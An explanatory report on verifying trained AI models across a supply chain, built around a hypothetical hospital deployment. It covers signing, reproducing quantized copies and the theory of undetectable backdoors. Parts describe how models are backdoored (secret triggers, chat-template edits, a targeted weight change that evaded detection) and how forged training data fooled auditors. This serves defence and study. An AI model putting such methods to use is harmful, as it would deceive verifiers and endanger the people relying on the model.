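# Trust between the producer, the operator and the verifier of a trained AI model

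## The parties, the handover and the ways trust can fail

A trained AI model is a set of files. The most important file holds the weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine what the model computes. Often one company trains a model and another organisation runs it. Between the two, the files pass through hosting sites, conversion tools and rented machines, and somebody may then have to judge whether people can rely on the resulting system. Researchers in AI governance call this verification, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines as the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about a system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. Which checks are worth making depends on whom the verifier already trusts, and about what.

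In a hypothetical example, a hospital group wants a language model to draft discharge letters and suggest diagnoses. The developer that trained and released the model is the producer. A volunteer compressed the weights to fit on cheaper hardware and uploaded the result to a model hub, a public site for sharing models. The volunteer, the hub and the company that rents the hospital its servers are intermediaries. The hospital group runs the model, so it is the operator. The verifier is a health inspector, who has to decide whether doctors can rely on the model. Real chains can be longer. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) also includes the providers of training data and the firms that adapt a general model to a speciality.

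The example is close to current practice. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals up to June 2025. They found that 48 of the hospitals had announced a total of 58 deployments of DeepSeek, a language model that a Chinese company had released for free use that January. Thirty-seven of the deployments were private, and 35 were meant to help with diagnosis. For 32, the hospital didn't give the model's version, so an outsider could not tell which one the doctors were using. Hospitals mentioned an assessment before deployment in 21 cases but never published its details, though they may have done more testing than they announced.

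Privacy is one reason to avoid a vendor's own service. Most cloud services require hospitals to send patient data to outside servers, which may conflict with hospital policy and privacy law, according to *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*. A hospital that runs the model on rented servers loses part of the privacy advantage, because it controls the software but someone else owns the machines.

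### What changes hands

To run a model, the operator needs the weights and the architecture code, which specifies how the numbers combine; a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads; a prompt template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the format the model learned in training; and a configuration file. Documentation accompanies these files. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases, lists 17 components in three classes. The least complete class includes the architecture, the final weights, evaluation results and descriptions of the model and its data. These are enough to study and modify a model, but not to confirm everything the producer claims about it.

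An inspector who checks only a model's weights may miss tampering in the smaller files that come with them. The chat template runs on every request, and Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, changed models' answers by editing it without changing the weights. An adapter, an add-on set of weights, can also change a model's answers while the original weights stay the same. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a repository may also contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. The producer writes the documentation too, and Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, point out that nothing prevents a publisher from lying in a model card, the standard description that accompanies a release.

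Compression adds a further step. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, a trial on hospital admission notes, used models with seven to eight billion parameters because 4-bit copies of that size fit on a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Producers typically publish only the full-precision weights and leave compression to the community. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in April 2026 in GGUF, the most common format for compressed models.

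A compressed copy of a model may behave differently from the original. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, the 16-bit version of a small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 68.90% on a test of emergency triage, while the 4-bit version scored 43.06%. This is only one model on one test, and other compressed copies may lose far less. Still, the hospital would be rash to assume that the developer's published scores apply to the file on its own servers.

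The form of the handover determines how much of this the hospital can examine. If the model is a public download, the hospital can have every file, and so can the inspector or anyone else. If the hospital licenses a copy, it also has the weights on machines it controls, but the contract requires it to keep them secret, so the inspector needs the developer's consent or a method that reveals nothing about the weights. Such licences seem to be uncommon. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* notes that a closed model could in principle run locally, but that vendors typically do not hand out the weights. If the hospital pays for access over a network, the weights stay with the developer and the hospital has no file to examine. The hospital only sends and receives text, and the developer is both producer and operator.

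### Five trust assumptions

A trust assumption is an assumption that a particular party is honest, competent or uncompromised in a particular respect. The hospital's inspector could start from any of five such assumptions, and she would check different things depending on which she chose.

Even if the developer is honest, a thief with a stolen password could replace the developer's file on the hub before the hospital downloads it. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which could have let strangers upload files under other people's names. They also describe attackers who registered names resembling those of reputable organisations. Trusting the developer doesn't protect the hospital from either attack, because the hospital still doesn't know whether it received the files that the developer released.

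An honest developer can also release a model that someone else has corrupted. An outsider might plant false drug doses on web pages that the developer later collects as training text. Meiklejohn and colleagues list attacks on PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software in which developers build most models. They also list one documented case of interference with training itself, after which ByteDance fired an intern, according to press reports of October 2024. Checks on the files will still succeed in such cases, because the files are exactly what the developer meant to send. *Modelstamp* (2026), which describes a way to check model files before a program loads them, lists among its assumptions that the check preserves evidence about a recorded state but cannot establish that the state deserved trust. The inspector therefore still has to ask what went into the model, and whether the developer knows.

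A dishonest producer is the hardest case. A developer with a commercial stake might train the model to favour one manufacturer's drug whenever a doctor's note contains a certain phrase. This would be a backdoor, which is behaviour deliberately placed in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, according to the definition in *BadTemplate* (2026). Ordinary tests miss a backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger, and cryptographers have constructed some backdoors that no feasible inspection would find.

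A producer that knows the test in advance can deceive the verifier without using a trigger. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) did this by forging the training data and leaving the training procedure alone. Their honestly trained model scored over 99% on the auditor's dataset and under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. Repeating the volunteer's compression and comparing the results doesn't expose a dishonest producer either. Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that honest compression of malicious weights can be reproduced exactly. If the producer is dishonest, the model's behavior on untested inputs remains unknown.

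A month after the inspection, the hospital's IT department, under pressure to cut server rent, could swap the approved model for a smaller one. An automatic update could also replace the model, as could the company that owns the servers, and nobody needs to intend harm. Luck and colleagues give the parallel case of an insurer that passes an audit with one model and then decides claims with another. Even perfect knowledge of the approved model does not establish which model is producing today's answers.

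The verifier can fail too. An inspector might take her fee from the developer, run the same 200 cases at every hospital, and let the developer see them beforehand. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable to forged training data; many of those schemes assume public test sets. An inspector can also leak a licensed model's weights or a key. In some checking schemes, the party making the record and the party checking it share one secret key, and *Modelstamp* acknowledges that anyone who obtains that key can manufacture valid evidence.

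Much of the technical literature leaves out such failures. Luck and colleagues and *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) both assume an "honest-but-curious" auditor, who follows the agreed procedure but would read any secret they could access. *Modelstamp* excludes a compromised verifier from the threats it protects against. Neither approach gives the hospital's patients a reason to believe the inspector's report.

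### Four claims behind the word "integrity"

Writers on these problems use "integrity" for at least four different claims:

1. These are the producer's files.
2. The producer made them as stated.
3. The model behaves as stated.
4. This model is the one running now.

Meiklejohn and colleagues mean the first when they define model integrity as assurance that the models on a hub are the ones their owners intended to publish. Spoczynski and Melara mean the second when they write that a model's integrity depends on the integrity of its training data, and the fourth when they discuss monitoring at run time. Fogel and colleagues use "integrity violation" for an attack that makes a model give subtly wrong answers, which concerns the third.

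Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the others. The model in the forged-data experiment would get more than seven in ten fresh cases wrong even if it had come from the producer's own files by the stated training procedure and was the model in use. Conversely, a model that a stranger has harmlessly recompressed might behave well but would not be the producer's file. A model can also change after it is checked. Spoczynski and Melara describe a gap in ordinary practice, where a computer's main processor checks a model and then moves it to the graphics processor that will run it. Someone could alter the data between those two steps, so that the model that runs is not the one that passed the check.

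Taken literally, the first claim is false for the hospital's compressed copy, because the developer vouched for the full-precision weights and the rented servers hold different bytes. The inspector can hope to support a weaker claim, that the copy was made from the developer's files by a known and faithful conversion.

### The cryptographic tools

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard algorithm computes from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. The hospital can compute the hash of its download and compare it with the value the developer published. If the two match, the download is identical to the developer's file, provided the published value came from the developer.

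A digital signature supplies that missing link. The holder of a secret key signs a file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who vouched for the file. Model signing, which applies this method to model releases, addresses only the first claim. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that users learn nothing from a signature alone about what a model does or how its producer made it. Liu and Tsai add that a dishonest converter's signature on a sabotaged file is just as valid as one on a good file.

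Neither tool shows what a server is running. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) describes a fraud-detection design in which the server attaches the registered model's hash to each answer and signs both together. The paper acknowledges that a compromised server could still run another model, but suggests that the hashes would then disagree. That seems optimistic, because the registered hash isn't secret and a compromised server with access to the signing key could attach it to any answer.

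A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The developer publishes a value that fixes the model without revealing it (cryptographers call these two properties binding and hiding) and can later reveal the model to show that it has not changed. The developer has to commit before the inspector chooses her test cases, because a developer who has already seen the cases can commit to a model built to pass them.

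With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A developer could prove that the committed model scores above 90% on the inspector's cases without showing the inspector any weights. *Show Me You Comply* describes this as a relocation of trust. The inspector no longer needs the developer to be honest, but she does need the cryptography to be sound and the proof to refer to the right model. The forged-data attack succeeded against schemes of this kind, even though the proofs were valid, because the producer had seen the test.

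A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs code in isolation and signs a statement, called an attestation, of what it ran. Spoczynski and Melara use Intel's version, which protects a virtual machine from the software that controls the physical computer, and therefore from whoever administers a rented server. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes putting both the developer's weights and the auditor's test into such an environment, so that neither party sees the other's secret. The attestation includes hashes of the weights and the code, and users can later check that their answers come from the audited model. The inspector then has to trust the processor's maker, and the attestation is only as informative as the test.

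## Checking that a copy is the one the producer released

Suppose the inspector trusts the developer to have trained the model honestly and competently, but trusts nobody who handled it afterwards. She only wants to know whether the hospital received the model the developer released. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) names three places where someone could tamper with a model on its way to the user: in transit, at the hub, or on the user's own storage.

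The damage an attacker could do with each of the leaked Hugging Face tokens depends on how many models its owner can change, and some maintainers can change hundreds. Meiklejohn and colleagues also cite researchers who found over a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face, and attacks on services that convert models into safer file formats.

A published hash doesn't help if the attacker can replace it along with the model, as *Modelstamp* points out, so the hospital needs the developer's signature.

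### How a producer signs a model

The main tools for signing models build on Sigstore, a set of open-source tools and public services for signing software. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), with Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, released a version for models. It then published the file format as the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, or OMS.

The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. A single signature covers the whole list, which can include the configuration and the tokenizer as well as the weights (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine genuine files from different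 releases and every signature would still be valid. It also demonstrates the single signature on a small IBM model. Deleting one configuration file from the signed folder made verification fail, although the weights had not changed.

Hashing takes nearly all the time for large models. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed Llama-3.1-8B, about 30 GB of files, in 1.5 seconds and Llama-3.1-405B, at 2.3 TB, in 32 minutes. The time is negligible for a model the size of the hospital's.

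The next step ties the signature to a person or organisation. Older schemes require developers to guard a secret key for years, which Sigstore avoids. The developer logs in to an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token that proves who logged in. The signing program then creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the public key to the developer's identity. The certificate typically expires within minutes. Once the program has signed the manifest, nobody needs the private key again, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

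The program then sends the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a public log that people can add entries to but not change or remove them from. Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash is computed from the two below it, up to a single root. A short list of neighbouring hashes proves that an entry is in the log, because anyone can use it to recompute the root from that entry. Rekor returns this list, and the developer publishes it with the signature and the certificate in a small file next to the model.

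To verify the model, the hospital tells its program whose signature to expect and which identity provider should have confirmed the signer's identity. The program checks the certificate, the proof from the log and the signature. It then recomputes the hash of every file and compares each with the manifest. Excluding the hashing, this takes about six milliseconds and needs no network connection.

The hospital must know whose signature to expect, because an impostor can also sign a model. Someone can register a name resembling that of Llama's publisher and sign a sabotaged model with a signature that is valid for the impostor's name. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore tells users to decide which identities they trust before they validate anything. The hospital should learn the developer's signing identity from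 a source other than the download page, such as a contract.

CoSAI recommends that developers sign a model as soon as training ends. Otherwise, an insider could alter the model before publication, and the developer would sign the altered version. A second signature at publication can show that the release was authorised.

### What the public log can and cannot do

The idea of a public log comes from website security. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which records certificates in public logs so that a site's owner can look for ones they never requested. A logged certificate can still be bad, but logging it gives the owner a chance to discover it.

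Sigstore's log works in the same way. A thief who takes over the developer's login can obtain a certificate, sign a sabotaged model and enter the signature in Rekor. Every check at the hospital will then succeed. But the entry is public, so a developer that watches the log will see a signature it did not make and can warn its users. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a rogue insider who releases a model as if the company had signed it. Meiklejohn and colleagues chose detection because security engineers have never managed to stop people from leaking credentials or falling for impostors.

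This protection depends on somebody reading the log. If a hospital downloads the sabotaged model on Monday and the developer doesn't check the log until Friday, the hospital is unprotected until then. Google seems to overstate the protection slightly when, in announcing the model-signing library, it claims that the log rules out "split-view" attacks, in which an attacker gives one victim a different model from everyone else. If an attacker with the developer's login signed a special version for one hospital, the log would hold two signatures for what should be one release. Anyone who compared them would notice, but the hospital would not if it only confirmed that its own copy had an entry.

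The choice of identity provider also matters. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could serve as the identity provider, so that publishers sign automatically when they upload. This would probably lead more people to sign, but anyone who took over a publisher's hub account might then be able to put a valid signature on a malicious upload. A separate login would give the attacker a second obstacle.

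Some tools use a shared secret instead of a signature. The developer and the hospital both hold a key K. The developer uses K and the record M, which contains the model's hash, to compute a tag t = HMAC_K(M), where HMAC is a standard method for making such tags. The hospital repeats the calculation and compares the results. A match shows that someone who holds K made the tag, but that could be either the developer or the hospital. The hospital could therefore alter the model and make a new tag, and the inspector could not tell which of the two had done so.

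*Modelstamp* reports trials in which a replayed old record also passed this check. A signature does identify the developer, because the public key the hospital holds can only check signatures, not make them.

### Checking before the model loads

A signature protects the hospital only if a model that fails the check cannot run. CoSAI advises users to verify a model immediately after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it from disk into memory.

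Common serving software doesn't check by default that a model is the one its producer released. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on clusters of servers. Usually, a helper program fetches the model each time a new copy of the service starts. By then the cluster has finished its security checks, so the model goes into service unverified. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed a fix, which the KServe community was still reviewing when he wrote the paper.

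His measurements show that the check need not slow delivery much, so delay is a poor reason to skip it. For a 140 GB download, roughly the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight, computing the hash while the file arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Reading the file again afterwards to hash it added 53%.

The proposal also requires the software to treat a missing signature like a bad one and refuse to start, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. This also lets the attacker keep the service down, which Kliukovkin accepts as the right trade-off. A hospital would probably agree if its doctors can work without the model for a day.

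A model with a genuine signature can also be out of date. If the developer fixed a dangerous error in version 2, a hostile hub could serve version 1, which still carries the developer's valid signature. The hospital therefore has to check the model's name and version as well as the signer. CoSAI states that signing completely eliminates the risk that a malicious distributor alters a model. This is fair if users verify the signature, but a distributor can still do harm with an unaltered model, for example by serving an old version.

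The KServe design verifies the model files only once, when the service first starts. Someone with access to the running system could change them afterwards, and if only the model server restarts, it reloads them without another check. Gan and Ghodsi reduce this risk by computing the hashes on the graphics processor while the model loads into its memory. They report speeds up to 269 times those of a baseline that hashes on the main processor, which makes it practical to verify the model at every load. Their system still assumes that the machine doing the checking is secure. The hospital rents its servers, so it can't assume this without evidence from the hardware.

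### Few publishers sign and few users check

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with personal keys. Two studies cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues, from 2023 and 2024, found that fewer than 2% of its models used the feature. Both studies measured this older scheme and predate OMS, so they don't show how common Sigstore signatures are now. Some large publishers have adopted OMS. NVIDIA, for example, signs the models in its own catalogue, according to Kliukovkin, who adds that operators still have to arrange verification by hand.

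Other software registries suggest that voluntary signing rarely catches on. The Python Package Index once let authors sign their packages, but few did, nobody could verify a significant portion of the signatures, and the maintainers dropped the feature in 2023. Maven Central, a registry for Java packages, requires signatures instead. Hubs could make signing the default for every upload, as Meiklejohn and colleagues propose, which would probably get more models signed than further appeals to publishers.

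Users are no more careful. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen and Le (2026) searched open-source software for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as vulnerable. They found 3,757 of the models in use or at least referenced, across more than 5,000 code repositories, and found no evidence that the developers verified where the models came from. The sample leans towards careless projects, since a careful one would be less likely to use a flagged model. A signature also wouldn't have helped where the publisher itself had uploaded something unsafe. Still, no pattern of use included a provenance check, which is a poor sign.

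Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) warn in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that signing only the weights leaves the templates and configuration open to tampering. Signing the whole bundle closes this gap. OMS supports this, but the publisher still has to include every file, and the user has to notice any file that the manifest doesn't list. The hospital's compressed copy is a GGUF file, which contains the chat template and tokenizer as well as the weights, so one hash covers them all. The signature would not cover a template that the hospital's own software supplies when it starts the model.

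### Compressed copies

The developer's signature covers only the full-precision files, so the hospital cannot use it to verify the volunteer's compressed copy. CoSAI says that anyone who converts a model should sign the result as a new artifact. The hospital would then know who compressed the model, but not whether that person started from the developer's weights and compressed them faithfully. Liu and Tsai explain that whoever converts a model is usually not the party that signed the original, so no signature links the two files.

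Someone can check that a compressed copy came from the released model by repeating the compression from the same inputs and comparing the results byte for byte. This is called re-derivation. Ordinary software projects do something similar on a large scale. In continuous tests, over 96% of the packages in a release of Debian Linux come out identical when built twice under deliberately varied conditions.

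Liu and Tsai set out to measure how many compressed models allow this. They describe a compressed file as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where T is the compression program and W the full-precision weights. The recipe θ fixes how many bits each part of the model gets. C is calibration data, a set of statistics on how much each weight matters, which the converter collects by running the model on sample text. M stands for the tokenizer, template and other metadata, and E for the environment: the version of the program, the compiler that built it, and the type of processor. A verifier needs all of them.

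A survey in August 2026 examined one file from each of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, except for two that contained no GGUF weights. None of the 198 files came with a record of all the inputs used to make it. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them, under a generous rule that accepts weights from the model's declared parent. All 198 lacked a record of the computing environment, partly because the GGUF format has no field for it. Nineteen model cards named the release of llama.cpp, the program that usually does the compression, but none gave the compiler or the type of processor.

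The result of 0 out of 198 describes what publishers disclose, not whether anyone can reproduce the files. The second part of the study shows that people often can. Liu and Tsai chose four repositories whose publisher had disclosed an unusual amount and tried to reproduce two files from each, one at about 4 bits per weight and one at 8. They ran the compression on a machine with an x86 processor, the type in most servers, and on an Apple computer with an ARM processor.

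| Model | File | From the model card alone | Missing settings supplied, x86 | Missing settings supplied, ARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4-bit | no | yes | yes |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8-bit | no | yes | no |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4-bit | no | yes | yes |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 8-bit | no | yes | no |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4-bit | no | yes | yes |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8-bit | no | yes | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit | no | no | no |
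| Qwen2.5-7B | 8-bit | yes | yes | yes |
| Total identical | | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

One of the two settings that made the difference was the recipe. The publisher had given some parts of the model more bits than the standard recipe for a label such as "Q4_K_M" does. For the smallest model, following the label alone reproduced none of the publisher's 23 compressed versions, while following the actual recipe reproduced all 23. The standard settings don't generate this recipe, but the verifier can read it from the header of the compressed file.

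The other setting affects rounding. It controls whether the compiler may have the processor calculate a × b + c as one operation, which rounds once, or as two, which round twice. Compression stores weights in small blocks, each with a scale, so that a weight is roughly the scale times a small whole number. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. When two candidates nearly tie, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks, and therefore the stored numbers. Switching off the combined operation made the two machines agree on all four compression types that Liu and Tsai compared in a separate test. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.06%, which was within the margin of error. As of September 2026, llama.cpp did not switch off the combined operation by default.

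The 4-bit file of the 7B model came from an older release whose behavior depends on the exact processor it is built on, and none of six attempted configurations matched the file. On ARM, two of the 8-bit files differed in a single part, where different bytes represented the same numbers. An inspector who required identical bytes would reject those two harmless files.

Calibration data causes more trouble. The smallest model's card links to the sample text that the publisher used, so Liu and Tsai tried to recompute the statistics from it. None of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet compressing with the recomputed values changed 141 of the model's 335 parts. A verifier therefore needs the converter's original calibration file and a hash that identifies it. The verifier can tell from the hash which file the converter used, but not whether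 that file was harmless.

The volunteer usually converts the developer's release into a full-precision GGUF file before compressing it. Liu and Tsai reproduced this conversion exactly for a fifth repository, the only one for which they checked it, which extends the chain back to the developer's own weights for that repository. The eight target files came from one publisher and one model family, so the result of 7 out of 8 can't be used as an estimate for the other repositories in the sample. Someone willing to guess the environment can reproduce at least three of the 198 files, but the true number is unknown.

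### Accepting a near match

If exact reproduction fails, the verifier might accept a copy that is nearly the same as her own. Liu and Tsai tested whether rounding differences can be distinguished from tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rounding slightly changed 0.22% of the weights. Random tampering moved each affected weight about 20 times as far, so a simple statistic could detect it once it reached between 0.02% and 0.2% of the weights. The higher figure applies when the verifier doesn't know which environment produced the copy, and in that case about two million altered weights could go undetected.

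Accepting a near match gives some protection against accidental changes and clumsy tampering, but very little against careful tampering. By making small changes to the stored numbers for a single word, Liu and Tsai got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistics detected the change. The attack worked on two of three prompts. This matters to a hospital because one wrong word in a discharge letter may be the wrong drug.

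Another shortcut is to re-derive only a random sample of the file. Suppose that the file consists of N blocks, that someone has altered m of them, and that the inspector checks k at random. Each check misses the altered blocks with probability 1 − m/N, so the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − m/N)^k

A model with nearly eight billion weights has about 30 million blocks of 256 weights. If a saboteur has altered 30,000 of them, or one in a thousand, an inspector who checks 3,000 blocks has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block. If the saboteur has altered only 30, that chance falls to 0.3%, and the inspector would need to check nearly three million blocks, about a tenth of the file, to get back to 95%. The approximation behind these figures is inaccurate for a single altered block, because it assumes the inspector might check the same block twice. The exact chance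 of finding that block is the fraction of blocks checked, so she would have to check 95% of the file.

Sampling is weakest against small, targeted changes. It also saves less work than it appears to, because the inspector has to know that the original weights she compares against are genuine, and with an ordinary hash she can confirm this only by downloading the entire full-precision file. Re-deriving the whole copy is better wherever possible. Some other compression methods run on graphics processors and may not give repeatable results, so they may need attested hardware instead.

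### What the hospital could do

Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a manifest of every input, including the environment and a hash of the calibration data. Independent volunteers would repeat the compression and post their results in a public log, so the hospital could rely on those results without repeating the compression itself. This would take little effort for new files. The publisher would have to switch off the combined rounding operation, record the program's version and settings, and release the original weights, the recipe and the calibration file.

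Until publishers do so, the hospital can more simply download the developer's signed weights, verify them, and compress them itself with llama.cpp, which can do this on an ordinary processor. The hospital then doesn't need to trust the volunteer, but the inspector has to trust the hospital's IT department or repeat its work. The developer could also publish and sign its own compressed versions. In either case, the inspector would still have to test whether the compressed model works well. Liu and Tsai cite a study of 327 GGUF files that found silently defective builds even among official releases.

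### Faithful delivery of a harmful model

All of these checks depend on the developer being trustworthy. Google likewise says its own guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the developer's training infrastructure. If the developer had planted a backdoor, every check would still succeed, even if the harm appeared only after compression.

A signature makes it harder for the producer to deny having released the model. A patient's lawyer could use it to show whose model it was, so signing seems more likely to expose producers to legal claims than to protect them. CoSAI claims instead that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails.

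## What inspection can find when the producer is not trusted

If the inspector suspects the developer itself, it doesn't help her to find that the signature is genuine and that repeating the compression gives the same bytes, because any fault would be in the files the developer meant to send. She has to look for it in the model's answers or weights, without knowing what she is looking for.

### What random testing can miss

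The simplest inspection is to give the model many test cases and read the answers. Suppose the model misbehaves on a fraction p of the cases the inspector might draw, and she draws n of them independently. The chance that she never sees the misbehaviour is

(1 − p)^n

If a fault has a probability p of 1/1,000 of appearing in any one case, a test of 200 cases misses it 82% of the time. About 3/p cases, here 3,000, give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing that many is feasible if a program can grade the answers.

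The formula holds only if she recognises every bad answer she sees, but a letter that recommends one manufacturer's drug may look sensible. If she notices only one bad answer in five, she needs five times as many cases.

Random tests are extremely unlikely to find a fault that appears only with a secret trigger. Suppose the model misbehaves only when a note contains a particular 32-character code, with each character a digit or a letter from a to f. A random code of this kind matches with probability 16^−32, or about 3 × 10^−39. A tester who tried a billion codes a second for ten billion years would have about one chance in a trillion of finding the right one.

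Ordinary notes never contain such a code, so someone has to insert it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier. The supplier could sell applicants a service that tells them which digits of their application to change. At the hospital, a drug company's salesperson might persuade doctors to paste a product code into their notes.

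A developer that wants the backdoor to work without an accomplice has to choose a phrase that doctors actually use. This makes the phrase easier to find, but an inspector may still miss it. If it occurs in one note in 100,000, the inspector needs about 300,000 test notes for a 95% chance of drawing it, while a hospital group that processes a million notes a year would produce about ten bad letters. The inspector would probably do better to guess the developer's motive and test for it, for instance by swapping drug names in otherwise identical notes, though this doesn't help if the trigger is a random code.

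### What "undetectable" means

Researchers had long called backdoors undetectable when existing tools failed to find them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defined the term mathematically and proved that some backdoors meet the definition.

Their definition starts from an honest training procedure, Train, which produces a model h. For simplicity, the model answers only yes or no, written as 1 and −1. A backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first, Backdoor, produces a model h̃ together with a secret key. The second, Activate, uses the key to turn an input x into a slightly different input x′ for which

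h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The edited input x′ must differ from the original input x by less than a fixed limit, so whoever holds the key can reverse the model's answer with a small edit.

Now let A be any inspection procedure that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such A and whatever the training data,

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

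Here n is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. The right-hand side means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n. A may use randomness, but its running time must grow only polynomially with n. So no feasible inspection flags dishonest models noticeably more often than honest ones.

The definition has two main versions, which differ in what A receives. In black-box undetectability, A can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while in white-box undetectability, A receives the model's complete description, including every weight. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a white-box inspector can run every black-box test and others.

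### Why the proofs work

The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The proof uses digital signatures. The dishonest producer adds a signature check to an ordinary model and keeps the signing key. The modified model behaves exactly like the original unless part of its input is a valid signature, in which case it gives the producer's chosen answer. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, and forgery is assumed to be infeasible. Her tests will therefore give the same results for both models.

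Even an inspector with the weights can't find such an input. But she may be able to see that the model contains a signature check, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues don't try to hide it. She could then reject the model for containing a check it doesn't need, without seeing it misbehave. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one without the key.

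The operator might try to remove the backdoor by training the model a little further. This may fail, because any neural network has an equivalent version of similar size that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. This seems less worrying in practice than in theory, because a hospital that tried to adapt such a model to its own records would notice that the model never learned anything.

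The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. The main one concerns random Fourier features, an older method that trains networks of the form

h(x) = sgn( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

An honest producer draws the numbers gᵢ at random from a bell curve and trains only the output weights wᵢ on data. A dishonest producer draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden regularity that only the key reveals. Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers already rely on the difficulty of these problems to protect data against quantum computers.

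After the random draw, the dishonest producer follows the honest procedure exactly, and that procedure is efficient. If an inspector could distinguish a dishonestly produced model from an honest one, anyone could distinguish the two kinds of random draw by training a model with each and showing it to the inspector. This would solve the lattice problem, so no such inspector exists if the problem is hard.

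A second white-box theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, the simple on-off units common in neural networks. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few of many variables. With either white-box backdoor, anyone who sees one triggered input can work out how to trigger the model on any other input. The signature version does not have this weakness.

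In the white-box constructions, the producer uses the agreed code and data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who wanted to rule this out would have to control the randomness too.

### What the theorems leave open

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, a capable producer can build some backdoors that nobody can detect. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too strong for backdoors in general, because an inspector may quickly find one built by a careless producer. They expect that backdoors planted through altered training data would probably fail the white-box standard for undetectability, because that method tends to leave statistical traces.

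The white-box result also doesn't extend to today's language models. The proof needs a layer of random numbers that training never changes, but training adjusts all of a language model's many layers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that nobody can write down the distribution from which a pre-trained model's weights come, so the proof has no honest distribution for the backdoored weights to match. The 2022 proof therefore leaves open whether backdoors in language models can be detected.

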